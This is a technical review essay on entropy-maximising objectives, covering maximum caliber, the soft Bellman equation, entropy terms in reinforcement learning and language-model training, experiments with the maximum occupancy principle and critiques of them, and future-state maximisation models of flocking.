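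If every place has the same number of neighbours, the two walks are identical and there is no drift. This is a discrete counterpart of Kappen's result for constant noise. One example is the corridor in which the record includes collisions with the walls.

The walk also shows how much maximum caliber depends on its reference distribution. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that maximising plain entropy over a finite set of states is equivalent to using a uniform reference. Maximum caliber yields the maximal-entropy walk, with its drift to the middle, if all permitted long paths have the same reference probability, but it yields the ordinary walk if that walk is the reference. An analyst predicting the motion of a pollen grain has physical reasons to choose the ordinary walk as the reference.

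### The soft Bellman equation

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an agent that chooses actions and receives rewards. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards plus α times its action entropy, where α weights the entropy. The highest total it can expect from state s is V(s). The value of an action is Q = r + γE[V(s′)], where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and E averages over the possible next states s′.

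In each state, the agent has to balance taking the action with the highest Q against keeping its choice uncertain. The best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Substituting these probabilities back into the objective gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp[(r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)])/α]

The name comes from this sum, which is a smooth version of the maximum. If two actions have Q values of 1 and 0 and α is 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. If α is 0.1, it does so 99.995% of the time. As α approaches zero, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the agent always takes the best action.

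With r = 0 in every state, the equation becomes

V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp[γE[V(s′)]/α]

The agent now maximises only the discounted entropy of its present and future actions. The size of α no longer affects its behaviour, because it only rescales V. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues obtain the same equation, with an optional extra term for state-transition entropy, for an agent with no external reward.

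In the corridor, where moves always succeed, setting γ = 0.9 and α = 1 gives a V of 9.58 nats in an end cell, 10.10 in the next cell and 10.23 in the middle. From the cell next to the end, the agent steps to the middle with probability 40.9% and to the end with probability 22.7%. As γ approaches 1, these probabilities approach those of the maximal-entropy walk. This follows from writing V(s)/α as a constant C plus ln ψ and setting C(1 − γ) equal to ln λ. The soft Bellman equation then becomes Σ_j A_ij ψ_j = λψ_i as γ approaches 1.

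This preference for the middle depends on what counts as an action. If every state offers the same number of actions and no state ends the process, choosing at random gives the maximum action entropy everywhere. V is then constant, so the agent has no reason to prefer any state. In the corridor, this would happen if walking into a wall counted as a separate action, because the agent would then have three actions in every cell, even though one of them would do nothing at either end. Empowerment would still be higher in the middle over a short horizon, because it counts only actions with distinguishable effects.

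### Why causal entropy leaves out chance

Ziebart and colleagues' principle of maximum causal entropy connects inference with the choice of a policy. Like maximum caliber, it starts from observed averages, which could include how often a driver uses motorways. It then maximises the causal entropy of the actions,

Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1})

where S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t. The numbers that enforce the observed averages play the part of rewards, and the solution is a soft Bellman policy.

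If the results of all actions are certain, ordinary maximum caliber can give the same policy as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The two methods differ when outcomes are random. Suppose α is 1 and an agent can take either a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble has an expected reward of zero, so the soft Bellman policy takes it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

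Suppose a programmer instead weights each path by its original probability times e^r, as in the maximum caliber formula, and derives the policy from these weights. The gamble gets a weight of (e³ + e⁻³)/2 = 10.07 and the safe reward gets e = 2.72, so the agent gambles 79% of the time. The weighting also changes the gamble's odds, giving the winning path 99.8% of the gamble's weight. This makes sense for inferring what happened after learning that the agent did well, but using it to choose actions amounts to assuming good luck. Using causal entropy avoids this mistake because it leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged.

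### Entropy as a cost of control

Kappen and the control theorist Emanuel Todorov use relative entropy to measure how far a controlled system departs from its passive dynamics. In Kappen's continuous version, this is the quantity K from his comment on the 2013 letter. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, a steady push that adds 2 units per second to a particle's drift adds 2 nats per second to the relative entropy. The controller minimises the relative entropy plus a cost for the task the designer sets. If C is a path's task cost in the same units, the best attainable path probabilities are proportional to q e^(−C), where q is the path's probability under the passive dynamics. This is the maximum caliber formula with a task cost in place of the constraint.

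Without a task, K is lowest when the control is zero, as Kappen's *Comment* points out. The controller therefore leaves the particle to diffuse, whereas a causal entropic force is supposed to push it to the middle of the box.

Todorov's version for separate states makes the reason easier to see. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and pays for changing them. The calculation gives each state a desirability z, which satisfies

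z(s) = e^(−c(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

where c(s) is the task cost of being in state s and p(s′|s) comes from the passive dynamics. If c is zero everywhere, z = 1 solves the equation and the controller changes nothing. The equation for the maximal-entropy walk looks similar, but it gives each available move a weight of 1. A cell with three moves therefore has a total weight of 3, and a cell with two has a total of 2. Todorov's passive probabilities add up to 1 in every cell, so extra moves bring no advantage.

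Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make the same comparison for policies. If an agent is penalised for departing from a default policy that chooses uniformly among n actions, its reward at each step is its action entropy minus ln n. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that subtracting ln n penalises states with many actions. An agent that follows the default gets ln 3 − ln 3 = 0 in a cell with three moves and ln 2 − ln 2 = 0 in a cell with two, so it is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent to entering a state with only one action, which matters for shutdown.

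### Entropy in the return and entropy in the loss

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm introduced in 2018 and widely used for simulated bodies and robots, applies the soft Bellman equation with neural networks. One network, the actor, represents the policy. Another, the critic, estimates how much each action is worth. Training moves the critic's estimate towards

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy π in the next state s′. The last term rewards unpredictable choices in the next state, and repeated updates carry this reward back to earlier actions. The entropy is therefore part of the return, the total that the agent tries to maximise over time. Designers use it mainly to encourage exploration while the agent learns to earn a reward. Many tasks offer the same range of motor commands in every state, so without a reward the agent would have little reason to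 prefer one state to another, unless some states ended the task.

Many other reinforcement learning programs add an entropy bonus to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. At each state the agent visits, the bonus pushes the policy towards a more even choice of actions. The bonus is not part of the return, so the agent gets no credit for actions that lead to states with more choices.

In the two-door corridor described earlier, one door leads to four exits and the other to a single exit. Without a reward or discounting, an agent whose return includes entropy chooses the first door 80% of the time, which makes all five routes equally likely and gives a path entropy of ln 5 = 1.609 nats. An agent with an entropy bonus only for the current step chooses each door half the time, and its path entropy is 1.386 nats. In the five-cell corridor, the current-step bonus produces an ordinary random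 walk.

A current-step bonus can still help an agent explore, but it gives the agent no reason to keep its options open. The agent may do so anyway if that earns more reward.

### Language models

Developers use both arrangements when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. The result of an action is certain because the program adds the chosen token to the text, so the entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the expected entropies of its tokens. A model can normally choose any token in its vocabulary at any point, so maximising plain entropy without a reward would produce random tokens.

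Developers therefore often use relative entropy, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it subtracted a penalty from the reward at each token, based on how far the model's probabilities had moved from the earlier model's. This puts the relative entropy in the return, so an early token can lose value if it leads to text where the two models differ more. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train R1 in 2025, puts the penalty in the loss instead. DAPO, introduced in 2025, drops the penalty. It also loosens a limit on how quickly unlikely tokens can become more probable, to keep the model's choices from becoming too predictable.

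None of these three methods rewards a model for reaching states with more possible futures. InstructGPT's penalty takes later text into account, but it favours text that the earlier model was likely to write. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training objectives in this much detail, so we can't tell from these examples how common each arrangement is in 2026.

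## What does the maximum occupancy principle change?

The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) makes path entropy the goal of an agent that chooses its own actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona published it in *Nature Communications* in July 2024. According to MOP, an animal moves to "occupy" as many future paths of actions and states as it can, and it eats because food gives it the energy to keep moving. This reverses a common account of motivation, in which animals explore because exploring helps them find food and other rewards.

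The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) replaces the causal entropic force with a policy. Wissner-Gross and Freer calculated path entropy from the passive dynamics, whereas a MOP agent calculates it for the policy it will follow and chooses the policy that maximises it. MOP also replaces the fixed horizon τ with an endless future in which later steps are discounted. Its agents live in worlds with energy, food and death, which the 2013 simulations didn't include, and most of the behaviour that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report depends on these additions.

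### The objective and its solution

An agent that follows a path of states s and actions a earns the return

R = −Σ γ^t ln [π(a_t|s_t)^α p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)^β]

where π is the policy, p gives the probabilities of the world's responses and γ is the discount factor. The weight α, which must be positive, sets how much action entropy counts. The weight β, which can be zero, does the same for state-transition entropy. The agent earns more when it takes an action that it was unlikely to take, and, if β is positive, when an unlikely state follows. Averaged over all paths from a state s, the return becomes the value of that state:

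V(s) = E Σ γ^t [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)]

A path is "unlikely" if it has a low probability under the agent's policy and its model of the world. The agent keeps no record of where it has been, so it gets the same reward for taking a path the thousandth time as the first. MOP therefore differs from theories of curiosity that reward novelty or learning.

The best attainable value satisfies

V*(s) = α ln Σ_a exp[(β H(S′|s,a) + γE[V*(s′)])/α]

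and the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its term in that sum. This is the soft Bellman equation with state-transition entropy in place of a reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution, and that a program reaches it from any starting guess by substituting its latest estimate back into the equation.

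*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example of what the objective rewards. An agent makes one choice and then stays where it lands forever. The action READ takes it to one of two states, depending on a fixed fact it doesn't know, so it would learn the fact from where it lands. The action NOISE takes it to one of two other states at random and teaches it nothing. With α = β = 1, READ has a state-transition entropy of zero, because its result is certain once the fact is fixed, and NOISE has ln 2. Their weights in the sum are therefore 1 and 2, and the best policy chooses NOISE two thirds of the time. With β = 0, the agent would choose each action half the time. The objective doesn't reward the agent for learning the fact at either setting.

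### Why entropy?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few intuitive conditions. They require the gain from a step, C(p), to depend only on the step's probability p, fall as p rises and change smoothly. They also require the expected gain from a two-step path to equal the sum of the expected gains from its two steps.

The requirement that a path's gain equal the sum of its steps' gains rules out most formulas for the gain. Suppose an agent picks evenly between two options and then evenly among four more, so that each two-step path has a probability of 1/8. If the gain were 1 − p, the path's gain would be 0.875, but the steps' gains would be 0.5 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25. With −ln p, the steps' gains are 0.693 and 1.386, which add up to the path's gain of 2.079.

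The proof starts with a path whose steps all have probability 1. Adding up the gains along it gives C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so a step with probability 1 must have zero gain. In a second case, a step of probability t leads to n equally likely options, which gives C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). The only smooth functions that fall as p rises and satisfy this equation for every t and n are C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive.

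However, the proof doesn't show that an animal or a machine ought to maximise occupancy. It also applies to the joint probability of an action and the state that follows, which gives action entropy and state-transition entropy equal weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then allow any mixture of the two, and by default their experiments give action entropy a weight of α = 1 and state-transition entropy a weight of β = 0. The value of β makes no difference when each action has only one possible result, but in worlds with chance events, the experiments mostly test an objective that the theorem doesn't single out.

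### Rooms, food and noise

The simplest experiment uses a grid of four rooms with 25 cells each. Narrow openings connect the rooms, and each room has food in its far corner. The agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells that isn't blocked by a wall. Each step uses one unit of energy from a store of at most 100, and food restores 10. An agent that runs out of energy enters an absorbing state in which its only action is to do nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, which gives the same value as a future that lasts 100 steps on average.

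Over as many as 50,000 steps, the MOP agent visited all four rooms. It reached every cell unless food restored very little energy. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation. An agent that moved at random starved before it visited much of the grid.

A third agent earned a reward for each step it stayed alive and a far smaller bonus for eating, meant to break ties between equally safe choices. To make its behaviour more variable, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had it choose at random 45% of the time, a rate at which it lived as long as the MOP agent. It spent most of its time near one food source, probably partly because of the bonus. It also moved at random equally often everywhere, even when it was about to starve, whereas the MOP agent varied its behaviour mainly where this was safe.

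When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the MOP agent a smaller energy store, it ate more often, much as an ordinary learning agent does when its reward for food is larger. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a reward. But the designer still decides how fast energy runs out, what restores it and what happens when it reaches zero.

The walls also influence where the agent goes. The agent has four possible actions in a corner cell and nine in the middle of a room, so its maximum action entropy in one step is ln 4 = 1.386 nats in the corner and ln 9 = 2.197 nats in the middle. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent nine actions in every cell, its behaviour changed. In open space, with no walls, energy or death, a MOP agent moves at random.

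In another version, one of the four rooms was noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it moved at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed put. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck watching static. From the middle of the room there are nine equally likely results, so with β = 0.3 the agent earns an extra 0.3 × ln 9 ≈ 0.659 nats per step. The MOP agent spent more time in the noisy room as β rose. It spent less time there as γ rose, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the danger of starving where it can't steer towards food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, since people also prefer noisy TVs under some conditions. It also makes the theory harder to test, because β and γ can be chosen to fit either attraction or avoidance.

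*Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, from the same group, reports that MOP agents are attracted by the chance to play with objects or use them as tools to reach larger areas. This resembles the 2013 tool puzzle, but these agents take the whole discounted future into account when choosing actions.

### A mouse and a cat

In the predator experiment, a simulated mouse shared a smaller grid with a cat. The mouse had a six-cell home that the cat couldn't enter. Outside it were an obstacle and a single food source in a corner. The mouse always knew where the cat was, and the cat moved partly at random but usually towards the mouse. A full store of energy lasted the mouse 15 steps, and one visit to the food refilled it.

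The MOP mouse often teased the cat and then led it around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when its store was full and took more risks to reach the food when it was close to starving. It circled clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. That second mouse made random choices 6% of the time, a rate chosen to match its lifespan to the MOP mouse's.

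This is because a reward maximiser always takes the better of two routes, however small the difference, while the MOP policy gives two nearly equal routes nearly equal probabilities. An agent that combined a survival reward with action entropy would probably alternate between them too. The comparison therefore shows the effect of including entropy, but it does not show that a survival reward would be inappropriate.

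### The cart-pole and the quadruped

The cart-pole experiment uses a different setup from the 2013 one. Wissner-Gross and Freer's pole started hanging down and could swing in a full circle. In the MOP version, the agent dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees from vertical or the cart reaches the end of its track, so the pole never has to swing up from below. The agent can push the cart left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing.

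An agent rewarded for staying alive held the pole close to upright, the position farthest from death. The MOP agent swung it from side to side over a wide range of angles, a behavior Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. All five actions are available in every living state, so only the risk of death gives the MOP agent a reason to prefer one angle to another, and it gains nothing by keeping the pole upright as long as the pole can still recover.

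Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then made the right half of the track unreliable, so that each push failed with a fixed probability. The MOP agent spent more time there as β, the weight it gives to random outcomes, rose, even though this shortened its life considerably at some settings. With β = 1, an intermediate failure rate attracted it most. This makes sense because a push that fails half the time has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while one that fails 10% or 90% of the time has only 0.325, and a high failure rate also reduces control. With β = 0, the agent avoided the unreliable half, increasingly so as failures became more common.

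The largest experiment used a four-legged robot in a physics simulator. The robot had too many possible states to list, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic and a reward of zero. It died if its torso rose too high or sank too low. It learned to stay up and walk around, and sometimes to jump and spin. A robot rewarded for surviving lived about as long, but made much shorter excursions and often hardly moved.

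In another test, the robot had limited energy and some food at a distance. The MOP robot went straight to the food, then wandered off in varied directions. It reached the food faster than the survival-rewarded robots, even though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues excluded one of those five robots from the analysis because it often failed to get there.

With continuous movement, unlike in the grid, entropy can be negative. The group's proofs don't cover this case because they apply to finite sets of actions. A motor command drawn evenly from a range two units wide has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but one from a range half a unit wide has −0.693. If staying upright required very precise commands, the agent could get less reward for living than the zero it gets for being dead. The quadruped still learned to stay up, but a MOP robot's aversion to death can depend on the units of its motor commands.

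### How fair is the comparison with empowerment?

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, reported that empowered agents in a cart-pole and a grid world kept to a small set of states and actions, while MOP agents explored and danced. The 2024 experiments gave the same result. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised five-step empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart-pole, an agent with three-step empowerment stayed close to upright.

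This outcome is unsurprising because the empowered agents followed the usual greedy rule, so they gained nothing from varying their behaviour once they reached a highly empowered state. In the grid, the empowered agent also looked only five steps ahead, compared with an average of 100 for the MOP agent. The difference is much smaller in the cart-pole, where the empowered agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead, holding each of its three actions for ten time steps, and the MOP agent's discount factor of 0.98 corresponds to an average of one second. The greedy rule is therefore a better explanation than the short horizon for why the empowered agent kept the pole still.

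Moreno-Bote and his co-authors designed these tests of their own method, and they judge the agents by behavioural variety, which is close to what MOP maximises. A fairer test would let an empowered agent add up its discounted empowerment over time, and would score both agents on something neither was built to maximise, such as how quickly they adapt when the food moves.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative β brings MOP closer to empowerment, because the agent avoids actions with unpredictable results. The match is only approximate, since with α = 1 and β = −1, four actions that all lead to the same state earn 1.386 nats, although their empowerment is zero.

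### When the agent can't see the food

In all these experiments, the agent knew the complete state of its world. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote removed this assumption in September 2026. Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step in the main version, a full source has a 20% chance of running out and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by going there. When it is elsewhere, it relies on its estimate of the chance that the source is full, which moves towards 50% as time passes. The agent can store up to 30 units of energy. A meal adds 15 units and each step uses one.

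Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extend MOP to this case by treating the agent's beliefs as part of its state and solving the same equation, again with β = 0. When its energy was above about 15, the agent wandered widely and often switched between the food sources. Below that level, it headed for food with much less variation. A round trip between the sources uses 16 units of energy, which may explain why the behaviour changes near 15.

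The MOP agent was compared with one based on active inference, which applies the free energy principle to choosing actions. An active-inference agent tries to reach states it prefers and to make informative observations. In this grid, it preferred all living states equally and gave starvation a low preference. A parameter d controls how strictly the active-inference agent picks the best action. At d = 0.8, it lived about as long as the MOP agent, and its choices were about as random.

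| Behaviour on the grid | MOP agent | Active-inference agent, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per thousand steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The MOP agent's choices were therefore no more random overall, but they took it much farther from food. The active-inference agent travelled between the sources less often than the MOP agent at every value of d, but its average lifespan rose steadily with d, from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10, where it spent 99.8% of its time at a single source. A cautious active-inference agent lives far longer than the MOP agent, so which one did better depends on how much one values exploring.

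The result also depends on the penalty that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote assigned to death. They gave starvation a preference of one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382, but they used 100. They say that at 1,382 the active-inference agent lived much longer but became almost deterministic, while at zero it could come to prefer starving. They chose 100 because it let the agent both survive and explore. This seems a fair way to treat the rival method, but it means the comparison tests only one tuned version of active inference. They also say that MOP has no parameter to tune. That is true of α when β is zero, but the designer still chooses γ, the list of actions and the rule for death.

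### Does the objective assume survival?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that MOP includes a survival instinct, because a dead agent has only one action left and so earns no more entropy. Alex Kiefer, of the company VERSES and Monash University, disputes this explanation in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter drifts towards thermal equilibrium, a state of very high entropy. Kiefer argues that an agent that sought only entropy should therefore find death attractive. MOP agents avoid death because the modeller has separated the agent's actions from the states of the world and assumed that a dead agent has no choices. In his view, this separation is a hidden constraint that the agent must go on existing, and active inference makes the same constraint explicit.

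A small calculation, which is not Kiefer's, shows when his objection matters. Suppose a living agent has two actions with predictable results, so it earns 0.693 nats per step with α = 1. Its dead body changes at random among eight conditions, with an entropy of 2.079 nats per step. The dead agent then earns 2.079β per step, which is more than the living agent earns if β is above one third. If β = 0, the dead agent earns nothing, so the agent prefers to live. Kiefer notes that the 2024 experiments used β = 0 by default, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

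Setting β to zero doesn't answer him completely, because someone still has to decide which states leave the agent without actions. In the quadruped experiment, the robot "dies" when its torso sinks below a set height, although an animal that lies down can get up again. This rule favors standing, much as a reward for standing would. MOP spares the designer from scoring every outcome, but the designer still defines failure by choosing the absorbing states.

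Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept Kiefer's comparison. They agree that MOP implicitly includes something like active inference's survival preference through its treatment of terminal states. In their own program, they set the value of every zero-energy state to zero. They still see an advantage in MOP because it needs no strongly specified preferences about which living states are better.

Kiefer also questions the claim that active inference leads to deterministic behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had proved this for one version of the theory, except when actions are equally good. Kiefer replies that in a fuller version the agent also infers its own policy, and that this inference favours high-entropy policies. The 2026 comparison partly addresses his point, since at low values of d the active-inference agent chose quite randomly and still stayed closer to food than the MOP agent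 did.

The group also applies the idea of intrinsic motivation beyond simulated agents, to natural behaviour, in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026). Kiefer's objection is harder to avoid for animals, because no programmer decides in advance which of their states count as dead.

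## What has future-state maximisation explained about groups and search?

In future-state maximisation, an agent looks a few steps ahead and makes the move that leaves it the most distinct future states. *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019) gave the method this name and used it to produce flocks. Related models use an entropy instead of a count of states. A program that plays video games grew out of the 2013 letter on causal entropic forces. All of these are computer models, and although some reproduce flocking well, simpler rules do too.

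### Path entropy as a forecast of group decisions

In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Richard Mann and Roman Garnett ask how a group will divide between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, and each door is equally likely to be the one with four. Mann and Garnett assign each agent at random to one of the five final options, so each agent has a 4/5 chance of taking the door with four options. Eight agents all take the same door 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin.

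Mann and Garnett say that this pattern maximises the group's average path entropy, even though the agents don't know which door is better. A calculation for two such agents, which is not in their paper, contradicts this. Independent coin tosses give an average path entropy of 2.773 nats, while choices with the predicted cohesion give 2.706. The predicted pattern is what an observer who doesn't know which door is better should expect from agents who do. Such agents tend to stay together because they respond to the same facts, and staying together does not in itself give them more possible futures.

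In the general version, every choice leads to a random number of further choices, and some branches may die out. If none do, every split of the group is equally likely, so eight agents are unanimous in two of nine cases, or 22% of the time. Dead ends make unanimity more likely. Mann and Garnett also derive a rule for individuals. If A agents have taken the first door and B the second, and no branches die out, the next agent takes the first door with probability

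(A + 1)/(A + B + 2)

With three agents behind the first door and one behind the second, this gives 67%. The rule resembles Weber's law, under which animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences. Mann and Garnett cite studies of insects, fish and people that support such a response, and others that found a sharper one. They suggest that many small decisions could add up to the sharper response.

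However, the same formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an unknown probability after A successes and B failures. An animal could therefore follow this rule by treating its neighbours' choices as evidence about the doors, without considering path entropy.

Mann and Garnett compare their entropy model with an earlier model of groups, in which a single member that spots a threat leads all the others away from it. If each agent has a 10% chance of spotting the threat, the earlier model predicts that 55% of lone agents avoid it, rising to 78% of agents in groups of eight. The entropy model gives almost the same result when dead ends are common. Because this comparison is between two models, it adds no new evidence about animals.

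They also sketch a version for continuous space, in which an agent is drawn to the average position of the others. Their formula supports this only if the others are close together. If two neighbours are far apart, the midpoint is the worst position between them, and the best positions are next to either neighbour.

Mann and Garnett see no clear reason why an animal would want more path entropy. They suggest that animals have evolved social rules that tend to maximise it. They acknowledge that their model doesn't cover groups whose members have conflicting preferences.

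### Flocks that keep many views open

In Charlesworth and Turner's model, each agent looks ahead for itself. The agent is a disc on an endless plane and detects other discs through a ring of 40 sensors. A sensor is on if other discs fill more than half of its field of view, so a state is a pattern of 40 on/off values. At each step, the agent can move straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to the left or right.

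Before it moves, the agent simulates every sequence of four moves, assuming that all the others will keep going straight. Each possible first move leads to up to 156 future positions. The agent counts the different views it would have from these positions and picks the move with the highest count. All five moves are always available, so the number of paths is the same everywhere, apart from collisions. Counting paths instead of views would therefore give the agent almost no basis for choosing a move.

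Groups of 50 agents formed a single flock with an alignment of about 0.98, where 1 means that all agents move in exactly the same direction. Charlesworth and Turner explain that an agent can most easily rearrange what it sees when it is near its neighbours. They attribute the flock's density to the number of possible views, since about 138 billion patterns have exactly half of the 40 sensors on, but only one has them all off.

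They compared the flock with published data on starlings and found three similarities. Its alignment was within 1% of a typical starling flock's, it blocked roughly half of each agent's view, and the distance over which the agents' movements were correlated grew with the size of the flock. They didn't fit the model to the paths of real birds, and they say they didn't set out to mimic a particular species.

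The agents also collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than in a control. Charlesworth and Turner describe this as emerging from the rule, since the discs can pass through each other without harm. But the program ends an imagined path at a collision, which removes all the views that would have followed. The programmers thus built in something much like an absorbing state.

Whether the flock stays together also depends on how far ahead the agents look. With horizons of fewer than four steps, agents increasingly left the group, and flocks that started out widely scattered broke into smaller ones. An agent that can't reach a more varied view within its horizon has no reason to rejoin the others.

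Animals are unlikely to examine hundreds of imagined positions before each turn, so Charlesworth and Turner trained a neural network on ten million of the agents' decisions. Given the current view, the previous view and the agent's speed, the network closely reproduced the flock without looking ahead, but it needed the previous view to do so. The result makes the proposal more plausible for animals but harder to test, because a trained reflex and explicit planning can produce the same flight.

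Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, replaced the count of distinct views with the entropy of the views. The two measures can favour different moves. Suppose one move leads to ten positions with four different views, which occur 7, 1, 1 and 1 times, and another leads to ten positions with three views, which occur 4, 3 and 3 times. The count favours the first move, but the second has the higher entropy, at 1.089 nats against 0.940. Turner calls the quantity a path entropy, but it measures the variety of views along the imagined paths, not the variety of whole paths. Fast agents with moderate turns formed aligned flocks like those of birds, while other settings gave rotating groups that Turner compares to fish and insects.

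### Why other agents form cells

In *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (2019), Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza obtained very different groups from a similar idea. They adapted Wissner-Gross and Freer's sampling method so that a force pushes each agent towards places where its imagined random walks can spread out.

With up to 800 agents, the pattern depended on the average distance between the start and end of an imagined walk. When this was 0.8 agent diameters, the agents were scattered at random. They formed short chains at 3.2 diameters, a labyrinth at 5.6 and a honeycomb of cells at about 10. The change from random scatter began when the imagined walks became about as long as the typical distance between agents. Hornischer and colleagues explain that agents in a chain give up room along it but gain more room on either side. They tracked the change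 by measuring the pattern's shape and the information shared between neighbours, but did not compare the patterns with those of any animal.

Path entropy probably does not produce these patterns. The imagined walks have the same noise everywhere and bounce elastically off other agents. By Kappen's argument, their path entropy should then be the same everywhere, as long as a path records velocity as well as position. The force in the simulation comes from the approximation, which measures how far each walk spreads.

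*Entropically Driven Agents* (Mircea Andrecut's 2025 article) shows that agents can form chains without foresight. Its agents wander at random on a grid and stop whenever they touch at least two others. They gather into long chains, and a connected cluster spans the grid once they occupy about 46% of it, compared with 59.3% for agents placed at random. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force. The stopping rule, which doesn't involve maximising future states, seems enough to explain it, since agents that meet others stop and so accumulate.

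Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated 125 agents that automatically tend to align with their neighbours but can also steer. Without steering, almost all ended up moving in the same direction. When each agent steered to maximise its empowerment, in this case its control over its own heading, a fourth outcome appeared. The group split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and its overall alignment stayed near zero.

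| Model | What the agent tries to increase | What it assumes about the others | Resulting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlesworth and Turner | Number of distinct views | They go straight on | One aligned flock |
| Turner | Entropy of views | They go straight on, or turn at random | Aligned flock or rotating group |
| Hornischer and colleagues | Spread of its own random walks | They stand still | Chains, labyrinth or cells |
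| Shah and colleagues | Control over its own heading | Their actions are noise | Two opposing streams |

The table suggests that "keep your options open" does not by itself predict how a group will behave. Neighbours give Charlesworth and Turner's agents more to look at, so the agents gather. For Hornischer and colleagues' agents, neighbours are obstacles, so the agents make room. In Shah and colleagues' flock, alignment reduces each agent's control over its direction. A modeller who knew only that starlings flock could choose Charlesworth and Turner's definition of options and leave out the others.

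### What would count as evidence?

Charlesworth and Turner show that their rule is sufficient to produce flocking. This doesn't show that birds use it, because many other rules also produce flocks. In standard models, for example, agents flock by aligning with their neighbours, staying near them and avoiding collisions.

Turner fairly objects that such models can't explain why groups align, since the programmer has built alignment in. Future-state maximisation offers a possible reason: an animal with many options can respond better to a predator or an unexpected opportunity. But its models assume this benefit without measuring it. A useful simulation would expose flocks that follow each rule to the same predators and compare how many members survive.

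Other motives can also lead to groups. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* reports that artificial fish learned to group under each of four other intrinsic-motivation algorithms, and that all four produced social behaviour at least as strong as that of the adult fish used for comparison. It concludes that grouping doesn't require a particular type of intrinsic motivation.

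Features other than alignment can have rival explanations too. In Charlesworth and Turner's model, correlations grow with flock size, as they do in starlings, and they count this in the model's favour. *Body orientation change of neighbors leads to scale-free correlation in collective motion* attributes the same feature to a simpler response to neighbours turning their bodies. For people walking in groups, *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'* derives the interactions from what each walker sees. This visual model needs no search through possible futures, and it outperformed an earlier model by the same researchers, which assumed that walkers know each other's positions and velocities.

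A test needs a case in which the rules make different predictions, and Turner provides one. Noise normally disrupts a flock, but when Turner's agents allowed for small random turns in their forecasts of the others, the flock became slightly more aligned. Alignment peaked when these turns were about 5 to 7 degrees per step, with misalignment in the largest group roughly half its level without noise. Turner argues that the forecasts were most accurate at this point because the neighbours' actual movements varied by about that much. At around 45 degrees, the flock lost its order.

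This would be hard to test on birds, because nobody can directly set the errors in a bird's expectations. Noise in the agents' actual movements is easier to manipulate, but it had a much weaker effect. It raised alignment within the largest group only slightly, and the rise across all agents was not statistically significant. Order broke down when the noise reached about 12 degrees.

Stragglers might offer a more practical test. An agent that maximises future views should stop returning to its group once the group is too far away to change its view within its horizon, whereas an agent following a rule of long-range attraction would still return. But a longer horizon could also explain a bird's return, so the experimenter would first have to estimate the horizon from other behaviour.

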